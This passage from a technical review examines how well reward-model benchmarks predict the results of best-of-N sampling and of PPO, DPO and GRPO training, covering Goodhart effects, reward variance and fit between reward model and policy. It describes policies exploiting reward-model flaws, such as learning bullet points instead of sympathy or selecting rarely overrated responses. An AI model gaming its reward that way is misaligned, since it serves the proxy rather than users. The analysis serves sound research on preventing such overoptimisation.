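| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Accuracy on the policy's own responses was the worst predictor for best-of-N sampling. It was the best predictor for PPO, but its advantage over accuracy on RewardBench's pairs was no larger than the variation between random samples of the policy's responses. Developers therefore may not need a new test for every policy, at least when the reward models differ only in label noise.

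The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. The most predictive pairs contained a middling response and a poor one for best-of-N sampling, and a good response and a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO optimises more aggressively, so the policy soon writes mostly responses with a high golden reward, and the proxy has to rank those correctly.

The subject of the prompts also mattered in best-of-N sampling. Accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with maths regret, while accuracy on other subjects reached at most 0.34. In PPO this advantage disappeared, and maths accuracy correlated at only 0.15 with maths regret. Training on one kind of prompt may affect how the policy answers the others. Rewriting the test prompts could also weaken the predictions.

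Using five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised the correlation between accuracy and regret, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The results also depended less on which responses were in the test. For a fixed total number of responses, fewer prompts with more responses each generally worked better, though the benefit shrank as the test grew.

However, ranking five responses takes more work than ranking two. When Wen and colleagues instead fixed the number of comparisons that simulated, error-prone annotators made, extra responses still helped with best-of-N sampling, but the gains soon diminished. Extra responses did not help significantly with PPO.

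### What accuracy would predict if errors were random

Wen and colleagues also worked out how accuracy and overoptimisation would be related in the simplest case, where the proxy equals the truth plus random noise:

$$r = r^* + z$$

The golden reward $r^*$ and the noise $z$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations $s$ and $n$. Even in this case, choosing the responses with the highest proxy scores favours those whose noise happened to raise their scores. This is the "regressional" form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

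Their formula for accuracy is an integral that they solve numerically, but it can be written more simply. For two random responses, the golden rewards differ by $\sqrt{2}\,sU$ and the noise terms by $\sqrt{2}\,nV$, where $U$ and $V$ are independent standard normal variables. The proxy ranks the pair correctly if $sU + nV$ has the same sign as $U$.

The point $(U, V)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. If $U$ is positive, its angle lies between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, and the proxy is right whenever the angle is above $-\arctan(s/n)$. The correct angles span $\pi/2 + \arctan(s/n)$ out of $\pi$. The same holds by symmetry if $U$ is negative, so

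$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{s}{n}$$

The next step is to find out how much of a high proxy score is real. For normal variables, the expected golden reward of a response with proxy score $r$ is

$$E[r^* \mid r] = \frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}\, r$$

If optimisation raises the average proxy score by one point, the golden reward therefore rises by $s^2/(s^2+n^2)$ points. When the spreads are equal ($s = n$), accuracy is 75% and the golden reward rises by half a point. At 90% accuracy, it rises by about 0.9 points.

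The normalised drop ratio compares the policy with one optimised against the golden reward, so it differs from this share. Let $m$ be the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal variables. Choosing the best of $N$ responses by proxy score gives an expected golden reward of $m s^2/\sqrt{s^2+n^2}$, while choosing by golden reward gives $ms$. The normalised drop ratio is therefore $s/\sqrt{s^2+n^2}$, the square root of the share that is real.

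| Accuracy | $s/n$ | Share of the apparent gain that is real | Normalised drop ratio in best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 3.08 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 6.31 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If this model were correct, accuracy would be all a developer needed to know. Choosing from more responses in best-of-N sampling would also always raise the golden reward, though more slowly than the proxy score.

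The experimental results don't always follow this pattern. When Wen and colleagues used the reward model with no flipped labels as the ground truth, the golden reward hardly dropped as they selected more strongly. With the model that had 15% of its labels flipped, the golden reward declined noticeably under nearly every proxy, even though some of the proxies had similar accuracy across the two cases. They attribute the decline to more complex forms of Goodhart's law, in which the errors are not independent noise.

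Rare, large errors are one way this could happen. Suppose a proxy is perfect except for one response in 1,000, which it rates far too highly. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the proxy's accuracy is at least 99.8%. But a sample of 1,280 responses has a 72% chance of containing one, and best-of-N sampling will then select it. With five responses, the chance is 0.5%. Reinforcement learning could make the problem worse, because the policy learns to write such responses more often.

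### Predicting the results of best-of-N sampling

Zhou and colleagues built RMB partly to predict how well reward models select responses. Its prompts, about 3,200 in all, cover 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, and most come from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Fourteen language models of widely varying quality wrote the responses. Zhou and colleagues formed these into more than 18,000 preference pairs, and into best-of-N lists in which GPT-4 Turbo had rated the winner above at least two other responses.

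RMB checked its predictions by having discriminative reward models choose the best of five responses to prompts from three other tests, two of general ability and one of safety. In some trials all five responses came from one language model, and in others from five different ones. Reward models that did well on RMB usually chose better responses. Best-of-N accuracy generally predicted the quality of their choices better than pairwise accuracy did, and RewardBench scores predicted it poorly.

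This is limited evidence about training because Zhou and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable. They also left generative reward models out of the check. A reward model's rare errors are unlikely to affect a choice among five responses. The best-of-N part of RMB may have had an advantage because it closely resembles the task it had to predict.

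Malik and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment for RewardBench 2. They had 113 reward models choose from 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The models' average results across the tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Scores in the Factuality domain predicted the results best, and Math scores predicted results in maths and coding especially well.

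The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a relatively weak language model. Malik and colleagues had also tried stronger ones, but these gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation could therefore be lower for a developer who wants to improve a strong language model.

### Training policies and letting people vote

Frick and colleagues tested whether their benchmark, PPE, predicts how much people like the trained policy. In the part with verified answers, all 32 answers to a prompt come from the same language model. The researchers generally kept only prompts where between 10% and 90% of the answers were correct, so that the reward model had a meaningful choice.

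With 32 answers, overoptimisation can be detected by calculating, for each number $K$ from 1 to 32, how often the answer that the reward model rates highest out of $K$ is correct. With a good reward model, this share rises with $K$. On the coding prompts, it began to fall for many of the reward models, because extra answers gave them more opportunities to choose an attractive but wrong one.

For the training experiment, Frick and colleagues selected nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt and reward model, the researchers used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and another from a random position in the ranking as the rejected one. They then trained one copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation. Users of Chatbot Arena compared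 the nine new policies with each other and with three unaltered models, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

| Reward model | Accuracy on verified answers | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
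| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 1172 |

The unaltered policy scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement that users could detect. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best and worst trained policies are 44 points apart, so users would prefer the best to the worst in about 56% of comparisons.

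Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on individual human votes predicted these scores best, with an overall correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots was almost unrelated to the scores. Accuracy on verified answers predicted them less well than accuracy on votes, probably because users care about more than correctness. The test votes also had the advantage of coming from the same website as the final votes and most of the training prompts.

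The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompts instead of by its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final votes. All nine reward models had done well on RewardBench, so the differences between their scores were small and may have reflected tuning to the test more than quality. A wider selection of models might have produced a positive correlation, so this result is not a reason for developers to choose a reward model with a low score.

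Even the correlation of 0.77 is uncertain, because with only nine reward models its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, so the best of them probably benefited from luck. The correlations can also depend heavily on a single reward model. In the table, the correlation between accuracy on verified answers and the Arena score drops from about 0.60 to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

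Direct preference optimisation also avoids some of the risk of reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new responses during training and can learn to produce the ones that the reward model overrates. In this experiment, all the responses came from the original policy.

### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues used the 17 reward models they had also tested on the PPE votes to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine of the reward models scored from about 50 to 69 on RewardBench 2, and their policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring of the nine produced a better policy than the highest-scoring. The three deliberately bad reward models, which scored 42 or less, produced policies that averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

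The other five reward models scored between 66 and 73 on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them averaged only 54.5 to 58.5. These reward models had a different origin from the policy or were trained on different prompts. Across all 17 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score predicts the results of best-of-16 sampling well (rank correlation 0.79) but not the results of PPO (about −0.04).

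More recent experiments have also found that reward models with similar accuracy scores can lead to different results in reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same initial policy with each of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the quality of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

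*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores roughly indicated a reward model's quality, but a higher-scoring reward model did not always produce a better policy. The weaknesses of particular reward models mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model led the policy to write longer and longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

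### Why the studies disagree

These correlations depend heavily on how much the reward models vary in quality. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 for best-of-N sampling across 113 reward models of widely varying quality. Frick and colleagues compared nine that had all done well on RewardBench, so other factors could easily outweigh the small differences in accuracy between them. Benchmarks are better at identifying bad reward models than at ranking good ones, and most developers have to choose between good ones.

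The type of error probably also matters. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which should produce errors fairly close to random noise, the case in which accuracy is most informative. Real reward models often share systematic biases, such as favoring long answers. These biases may lower test accuracy only slightly, but a policy can learn to exploit them on every prompt.

The experiments also differ in how strongly they optimise. Best-of-N sampling moves a policy by a KL divergence of about $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. This is 0.8 for the five responses in the RMB experiment, 1.8 for the 16 in the RewardBench 2 experiment and 6.2 for the 1,280 in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Stronger optimisation gives rare errors more influence. In reinforcement learning, the results also depend on when the experimenter stops training. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate version of each policy,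 which hides any later decline, while Lai and colleagues kept tracking their policies as training continued and saw one collapse.

The same trained policies can rank differently on different tests. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used several reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two automatic tests of general helpfulness.

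| Reward model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 23.7 | 42.3 |
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | 48.6 | 45.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 50.0 | 39.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 50.6 | 39.2 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 51.7 | 37.3 |

All four reward models roughly doubled the AlpacaEval score, but three of them lowered the Arena-Hard score. Their rankings on the two tests are exactly reversed, so no benchmark for reward models could have predicted both.

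The choice of statistic can also make a prediction look better or worse. Ma and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.26 for best-of-N sampling, but the same data gave 0.92 on normalised discounted cumulative gain, a measure that gives more weight to the top of a ranking. The 0.92 is less impressive than it looks because, unlike a correlation, this measure isn't zero when there is no relationship. A rival test with a rank correlation of just 0.09 still reached 0.70.

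### Measures that might predict better

Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic response, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with this reward model could learn to use bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

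To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each preference pair and check whether the reward model's explanation contained the same decisive reasons. On the RewardBench 2 pairs, 37% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed the check, compared with 20% of Qwen3-14B's. They then calculated the share of all pairs for which a reward model gave both a correct verdict and sound reasons. Across the reward models in their training experiments, this share correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

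Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Two of the six had also learned to match reference explanations by Gemini 3 Pro, which directly improves their score on the stricter measure. The results are a good reason to check explanations, since accuracy didn't predict the collapse. But seven reward models are too few to show how much better the stricter measure is in general.

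Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that tests should pay more attention to individual pairs of responses and to calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if the size of a score difference reflects how likely the model is to be right. The Chatbot Arena experiment supports the emphasis on individual pairs, but there is less support for calibration. Across the ten reward models that Wen and colleagues tested, calibration error had a correlation with regret of only 0.17 for best-of-N sampling and 0.06 for PPO.

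In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a small classifier on the internal state of a fixed reward model, instead of comparing responses. The classifier learns to recognise whether a response is harmless, helpful, correct, coherent, complex or wordy. They report that its accuracy correlates strongly with PPO results. However, a reward model's internal state can contain information that its score doesn't use. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, an ordinary chatbot with no training as a reward model, averaged 73.5 on the easier version of the test, close to the 74.4 of UltraRM-13B, a reward model of the same size.

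## Fit between a reward model and the policy it trains

How useful a reward model is in training may depend partly on the policy it trains. It scores only that policy's responses, and it may score some kinds of response more accurately than others, so it could be good for one policy and poor for another. Benchmarks rank reward models without accounting for the policy, so the top-ranked model may not be the best choice for every policy. A reward model that favours nonsense is bad for any policy, but the ranking of two decent ones might reverse when the policy changes. To test this, researchers have to vary both the policy and the reward model, and most experiments keep the policy fixed.

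### A hundred pairings of policy and reward model

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built ten policies and ten reward models from the same language model, LLaMa2-7B, mainly by varying the amount of training data. The policies learned from up to 10,000 example answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and the reward models from up to 100,000 preference pairs. The researchers then used PPO to train every policy with every reward model, and had GPT-4 rate the results from 1 to 10.

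Better policies and better reward models generally led to better results, but above a certain quality, improving either model no longer improved the trained policy. Lu and colleagues call this saturation. They checked whether this happened because the models couldn't handle the prompts used in reinforcement learning, and found that both did about as well on these as on the prompts they had been tested on before.

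They then tested how the reward model judges the policy's answers. The best policy and the fifth-best each answered 1,000 questions, and people with expertise in computer science chose the better answer in each pair. The best reward model disagreed with these choices 35% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but about 40% according to its main text. The appendix reports 60.5% agreement, which supports the higher figure. Larger models agreed with the human choices about as often, at 60.7% for 13 billion parameters and 60.4% for 70 billion.

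This mismatch is smaller than it sounds, because the reward model was not very accurate on ordinary Stack Exchange pairs either. Its accuracy there was apparently 66.1%, rising to 67.6% for the largest version. (The appendix lists these figures as the policy's performance, but policy ratings only go up to 10, so two column labels seem to be swapped.) The reward model therefore did about six points worse on the policies' answers than on ordinary pairs. Two policies with similar training may also write answers of similar quality, which are hard for anyone to rank. It is more telling that the larger reward models' small gain in accuracy did not carry over to the policies' answers.

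### Seamlessness and the SEAM score

When Lu and colleagues removed the prompts on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed, PPO produced a significantly better policy. Since nobody can afford human judgements for every training prompt, they looked for an automatic way to find the troublesome ones. They define the "seamlessness" of a prompt by two things: how badly the reward model misjudges certain responses, and how likely the policy is to write them. Their estimate, SEAM, uses a known good answer $y_{\text{good}}$ and a set of worse answers $y_i$:

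$$\text{SEAM}(x) = \sum_i \pi(y_i \mid x)\cdot\max\{r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_{\text{good}}),\, 0\}$$

A worse answer adds to the sum only if the reward model scores it above the good one. The three versions of SEAM differ in where the worse answers come from. In one, GPT-4 writes 30 deliberately flawed answers to the question. Another uses the answers to 30 similar questions, a technique called Contrast Instructions. The third uses automated attacks that alter the wording of an answer until the reward model overrates it.

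The name is confusing, because this formula gives a higher value to a worse fit. Lu and colleagues nevertheless discard the prompts with low scores, because they calculate the score differently. To avoid penalising long answers, they replace the probability $\pi(y_i \mid x)$ with its logarithm divided by the answer's length. This quantity is negative, so a bigger misjudgement gives a lower score.

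However, the substitution also reverses the role of probability. Suppose the reward model overrates two flawed answers by 2 points each. The policy could easily write one of them, with an average log-probability of −1.8 per token (a word or part of a word), but would almost never write the other, at −9.3. Under the original definition, the first answer matters far more. If the new term replaces the old one, the scores are −3.6 and −18.6, and the answer that the policy would almost never write counts as the greater problem. This may matter little within one version of SEAM, where the same method produces all the answers and their probabilities are probably similar. Probabilities differ much more between versions, because the automated attacks produce very unnatural text, with average log-probabilities below −9, compared with about −2 and −3 for the other two methods.

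Removing the lowest-scoring fifth of the prompts improved the trained policy (by 4.5%, according to the abstract), while removing a random fifth made no significant difference. The version with GPT-4's answers worked best and the one with automated attacks worst. Performance peaked when Lu and colleagues removed about 40% of the prompts. In another experiment, they kept the low-scoring prompts and used them to create extra training data for both models. This worked about 4% better than creating the same amount of data from random prompts, and about as well as creating it from all the prompts.

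These gains show that some prompts do more harm than good in training, but the harm may not come from a mismatch between a particular policy and reward model. Lu and colleagues compared the lowest-scoring fifth of the prompts for three different pairings of policy and reward model. Any two of these sets shared 64% to 72% of their prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Most of the low-scoring prompts therefore scored low for more than one pairing, although all the models came from LLaMa2-7B and had similar training.

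### Reward models from another lineage

The PPO experiments for RewardBench 2 provide clearer evidence that fit matters. Five high-scoring reward models produced disappointing results with the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Malik and colleagues had built three of the five on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as the policy, Llama 3.1 8B, but received different training afterward. The other two started from Tulu 3 8B SFT itself but were trained only on the Skywork preference pairs, whose prompts differ from the Tulu prompts used in PPO.

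| Reward model built on | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
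| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |

The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score improved it by only 0.4 points. The reward model in the second-to-last row was trained on the same preference pairs with the same settings, but started from a different language model. It scored five points lower on the benchmark but improved the policy by 6.3 points. The gap persisted when Malik and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The first RewardBench would have misled a developer in the same way, since the three Llama-based reward models also had the highest scores of all 17 on it.

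The best-of-16 results make this harder to explain. The three Llama-based reward models chose better among this policy's responses than any of the other 14. They could evidently judge the policy's initial responses, so the problem must be something that best-of-16 sampling doesn't test, such as how they score the responses that the policy learns to write later, or how far apart their scores are. The two reward models trained only on Skywork pairs, by contrast, were already weaker in best-of-16 sampling, where eight of the nine well-matched reward models beat them, so they may have had less suitable training data.

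Malik and colleagues had reward models rank the responses of eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that reward models ranked responses from their own model family slightly higher. Llama-based reward models ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Tulu and Qwen. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards responses like Llama's, but nobody has shown that this caused the poor results.

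Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. They base this on three reward models, all built on one language model, and a single policy. They did not use the Llama-based reward models to train a Llama policy, so the experiment can't show whether these reward models would have worked better with a policy of their own lineage or would train any policy poorly. A reward model can also improve a policy from a different model family. In the experiment described earlier, InternLM2-Reward-7B roughly doubled the AlpacaEval score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

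### Training on the policy's own responses

A developer can try to create a good fit by training the reward model on responses from the policy. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares this approach with two alternatives, for a policy based on Qwen3-8B-Base. The policy's win rate was 26.8% when the reward model was trained on the policy's own responses, 22.4% when it was trained on much better responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 30.7% when it was trained on both. But using both did not improve the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, which was 0.303, compared with 0.304 for the policy's own responses alone. GPT-4.1 labelled the preference pairs and also judged the win rates, so adding the Gemini responses may have taught the reward model little beyond how to predict GPT-4.1's judgements.

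A reward model that fits the policy well at first can lose that fit during training, as the policy's responses look less and less like those the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a remedy that needs no new labels, which is to repeatedly retrain the reward model on the old preference pairs, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is relatively likely to write. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, this worked better than ordinary PPO, which stopped improving early.

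Fitting a reward model more closely to the policy it trains can lower its benchmark accuracy. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports this for reward models that judge image captions. Retraining them on verified outputs of the policy made them better at choosing among the policy's captions but less accurate on the benchmark.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy in training also responds to the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study these distances through what they call reward variance. For a prompt $x$, it is the variance of the scores that the policy's own responses receive:

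$$\text{Var}(x) = E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses. PPO and related algorithms, known as policy gradient methods, raise the probability of responses with above-average scores. In the simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable number for each response, and the algorithm pushes that number up or down at the rate

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)$$

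If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, every push is small and the policy hardly changes.

Suppose two reward models score the same four responses, and two policies write these responses with different probabilities:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Strong policy | Weak policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 33% | 1% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 33% | 1% |
| C | −0.6 | 0.8 | 33% | 49% |
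| D (worst) | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1% | 49% |

Both reward models rank the responses correctly, so both have an accuracy of 100%. For the strong policy, the reward variance is 0.44 under Model 1 but only 0.04 under Model 2, which gives A, B and C similar rewards. The initial push towards A is 0.27 under Model 1 and 0.04 under Model 2, so the strong policy learns much faster from Model 1. The weak policy mostly needs to stop writing D, and Model 2 scores D far below the rest. For this policy, the reward variance is 0.08 under Model 1 and 0.82 under Model 2, and the push towards C is five times as strong under Model 2. A developer could not use a benchmark based only on rankings to decide which reward model to use for which policy.

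Razin and colleagues prove general versions of both points. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and fast with one that gets almost every comparison wrong, provided it scores one good response far above the others. They also prove that one reward model can work better than another for some starting policies and worse for others. The last two results assume the simple kind of policy described above, and all of them assume exact calculations that real training can only approximate.

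Best-of-N sampling, by contrast, depends only on which response the reward model scores highest, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. Low reward variance could therefore explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models did so well in best-of-16 sampling and so badly in PPO, but testing this would require measuring the spread of the reward models' scores on the policy's responses.

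Stretching the scores helps when small differences between them are reliable, but does harm when they are mostly noise. GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, stretches the scores for every prompt. It samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. In the example, this would cut Model 1's advantage in pushing the strong policy towards A from about sevenfold to about twofold. But the division also stretches errors. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's updates grows as the reward variance shrinks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model produced better and more varied responses without the division.

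### Testing reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy based on Pythia-2.8B, with the reward model ArmoRM as the golden reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many pairs contained the policy's own responses and how many contained responses from an existing collection. They also created a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking ArmoRM's scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts.

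| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (golden reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the increase in golden reward, while accuracy correlated at −0.28 on the policy's responses and −0.51 on other responses. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, at 0.94. The policy trained on ArmoRM's shrunken scores improved much more slowly than those trained with less accurate reward models. For the first pass or two, some imperfect reward models raised golden reward more than ArmoRM itself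 did, but with longer training, their policies' golden reward stopped rising sooner and could start to fall.

The negative correlation for accuracy on the policy's own responses is an artefact of the design. This accuracy and reward variance put the five trained reward models in exactly the same order, so their effects can't be told apart. Only the artificial model breaks this pattern, and it gives almost no signal on half of the prompts, so it will obviously train a policy slowly. The five trained models do show something more practical: ranking reward models by accuracy on other models' responses can give nearly the opposite order to ranking them by accuracy on the policy's own. Wen and colleagues found no such contrast, perhaps because their reward models differed only in the number of wrong labels.

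High reward variance does not guarantee a good reward model. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four publicly available reward models. One of these, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the highest golden reward.

### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies a reward model's errors by their effect on a policy during training. It uses the same rule as before, that the push on a response is its probability times the distance of its score from the average.

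Two kinds of error are usually harmless. If the reward model scores a response incorrectly but still below the policy's average, training will generally make the response rarer anyway. If the policy almost never writes a response, that response's score has almost no influence on training.

Other errors can help by keeping a policy from getting stuck on mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has a true quality of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a quality of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a quality of −1. The average quality is then −0.62. With perfectly correct scores, the push towards a response is its probability times the difference between its quality and the average. This is 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.284, for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the best, so the policy moves mainly towards the mediocre one. Once it writes little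 else, the average is close to 0.8 and training changes the policy only slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1 avoids the trap. The average score falls to −0.98, and only the best response scores above it. By the same logic, the policy may get stuck on a bad response that is common and has only a middling score.

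The proof assumes that learning about one response has no effect on the others. In real language models, mediocre and excellent answers are often similar, so training that discourages one may discourage both. Shang and colleagues show that if the two are similar enough, correct scores lead to the best response fairly quickly, while the error that was supposed to help can keep the policy from ever settling on it. Whether an error helps therefore depends on which responses the policy tends to produce and how it generalises, and a developer can't easily observe either.

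In one experiment, each prompt asked Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting rules. When the model already followed one rule much more often than the other, giving half a point for each rule could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could lead it to learn both. When it initially followed the two rules about equally often, both schemes tended to work.

Shang and colleagues also turned the classification into a test. Their harm-aware accuracy forgives a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. An item counts as correct if

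$$\max_k r(x, y_k^{\text{rejected}}) < \max\{r(x, y^{\text{chosen}}),\, \bar r(x)\}$$

If a reward model scores the chosen response 0.8 and the best rejected response 1.1, that is an error under ordinary accuracy. It is not an error under the harm-aware version if the policy's responses average 1.5, because both responses score below that average and training would make both rarer.

They trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each, and tested how well ordinary and harm-aware accuracy predicted the increase in golden reward. Harm-aware accuracy was usually the better predictor, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help. Test items from RewardBench 2 were much less predictive than items based on the prompts used in training.

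### Is there one ranking for all policies?

The theory shows that a single ranking of reward models can fail, but not how often it does. In Razin and colleagues' experiment with four public reward models, the one that produced the highest golden reward depended on the starting policy. This was also true when they switched to GRPO. However, the policies had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the golden reward came from another reward model used as ground truth.

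*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* reports mixed evidence on whether one reward model's advantage over another carries over between policies. In PPO with one policy, InternLM2-Reward-7B led to a coding score of 78.6 and Skywork-Reward-8B to 74.7. With another policy the order reversed, with scores of 59.2 and 67.5. Yet averaged over 20 benchmarks, Skywork-Reward-8B was slightly ahead with both policies, by 0.1 and 1.2 points. The paper's own reward model, POLAR, consistently beat conventional ones across several policies. With Llama-3.1, training with the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR gave a policy that was on average 6.7% better than training with a conventional reward model of 72 billion parameters. Although POLAR has the advantage of comparing each response with a reference answer, its results suggest that a large enough difference in quality between reward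 models holds up across policies, while small differences may not.

Developers can therefore use general benchmarks to weed out bad reward models, even before settling on a policy, but they still have to choose among the rest.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* recommends making that choice by testing how well each reward model picks the best of the policy's own samples. This is sound advice for best-of-N sampling, but it would have failed for PPO in the RewardBench 2 experiments, where the reward models that chose best among the policy's samples were among the worst for PPO training. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning would also need to check how widely each reward model's scores are spread, and probably to run a short trial. Malik and colleagues suggest applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of using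 the finished reward model. In their experiments, starting from Tulu and training on the preference pairs behind the highest-scoring reward model also produced a reward model that worked well for training the policy.

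## Whether the score depends on what the prompt asks

A response that is right for one prompt can be wrong for another that looks almost the same. A prompt-sensitive reward model changes its ranking when a small change to the prompt makes a different response the better one.

A reward model can do well on many ordinary tests even if its scores depend little on the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair usually address the same prompt, and the chosen one is often better written or more detailed. A reward model that has learned to recognise good writing will often pick the chosen response without using the prompt.

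### Contrast Instructions

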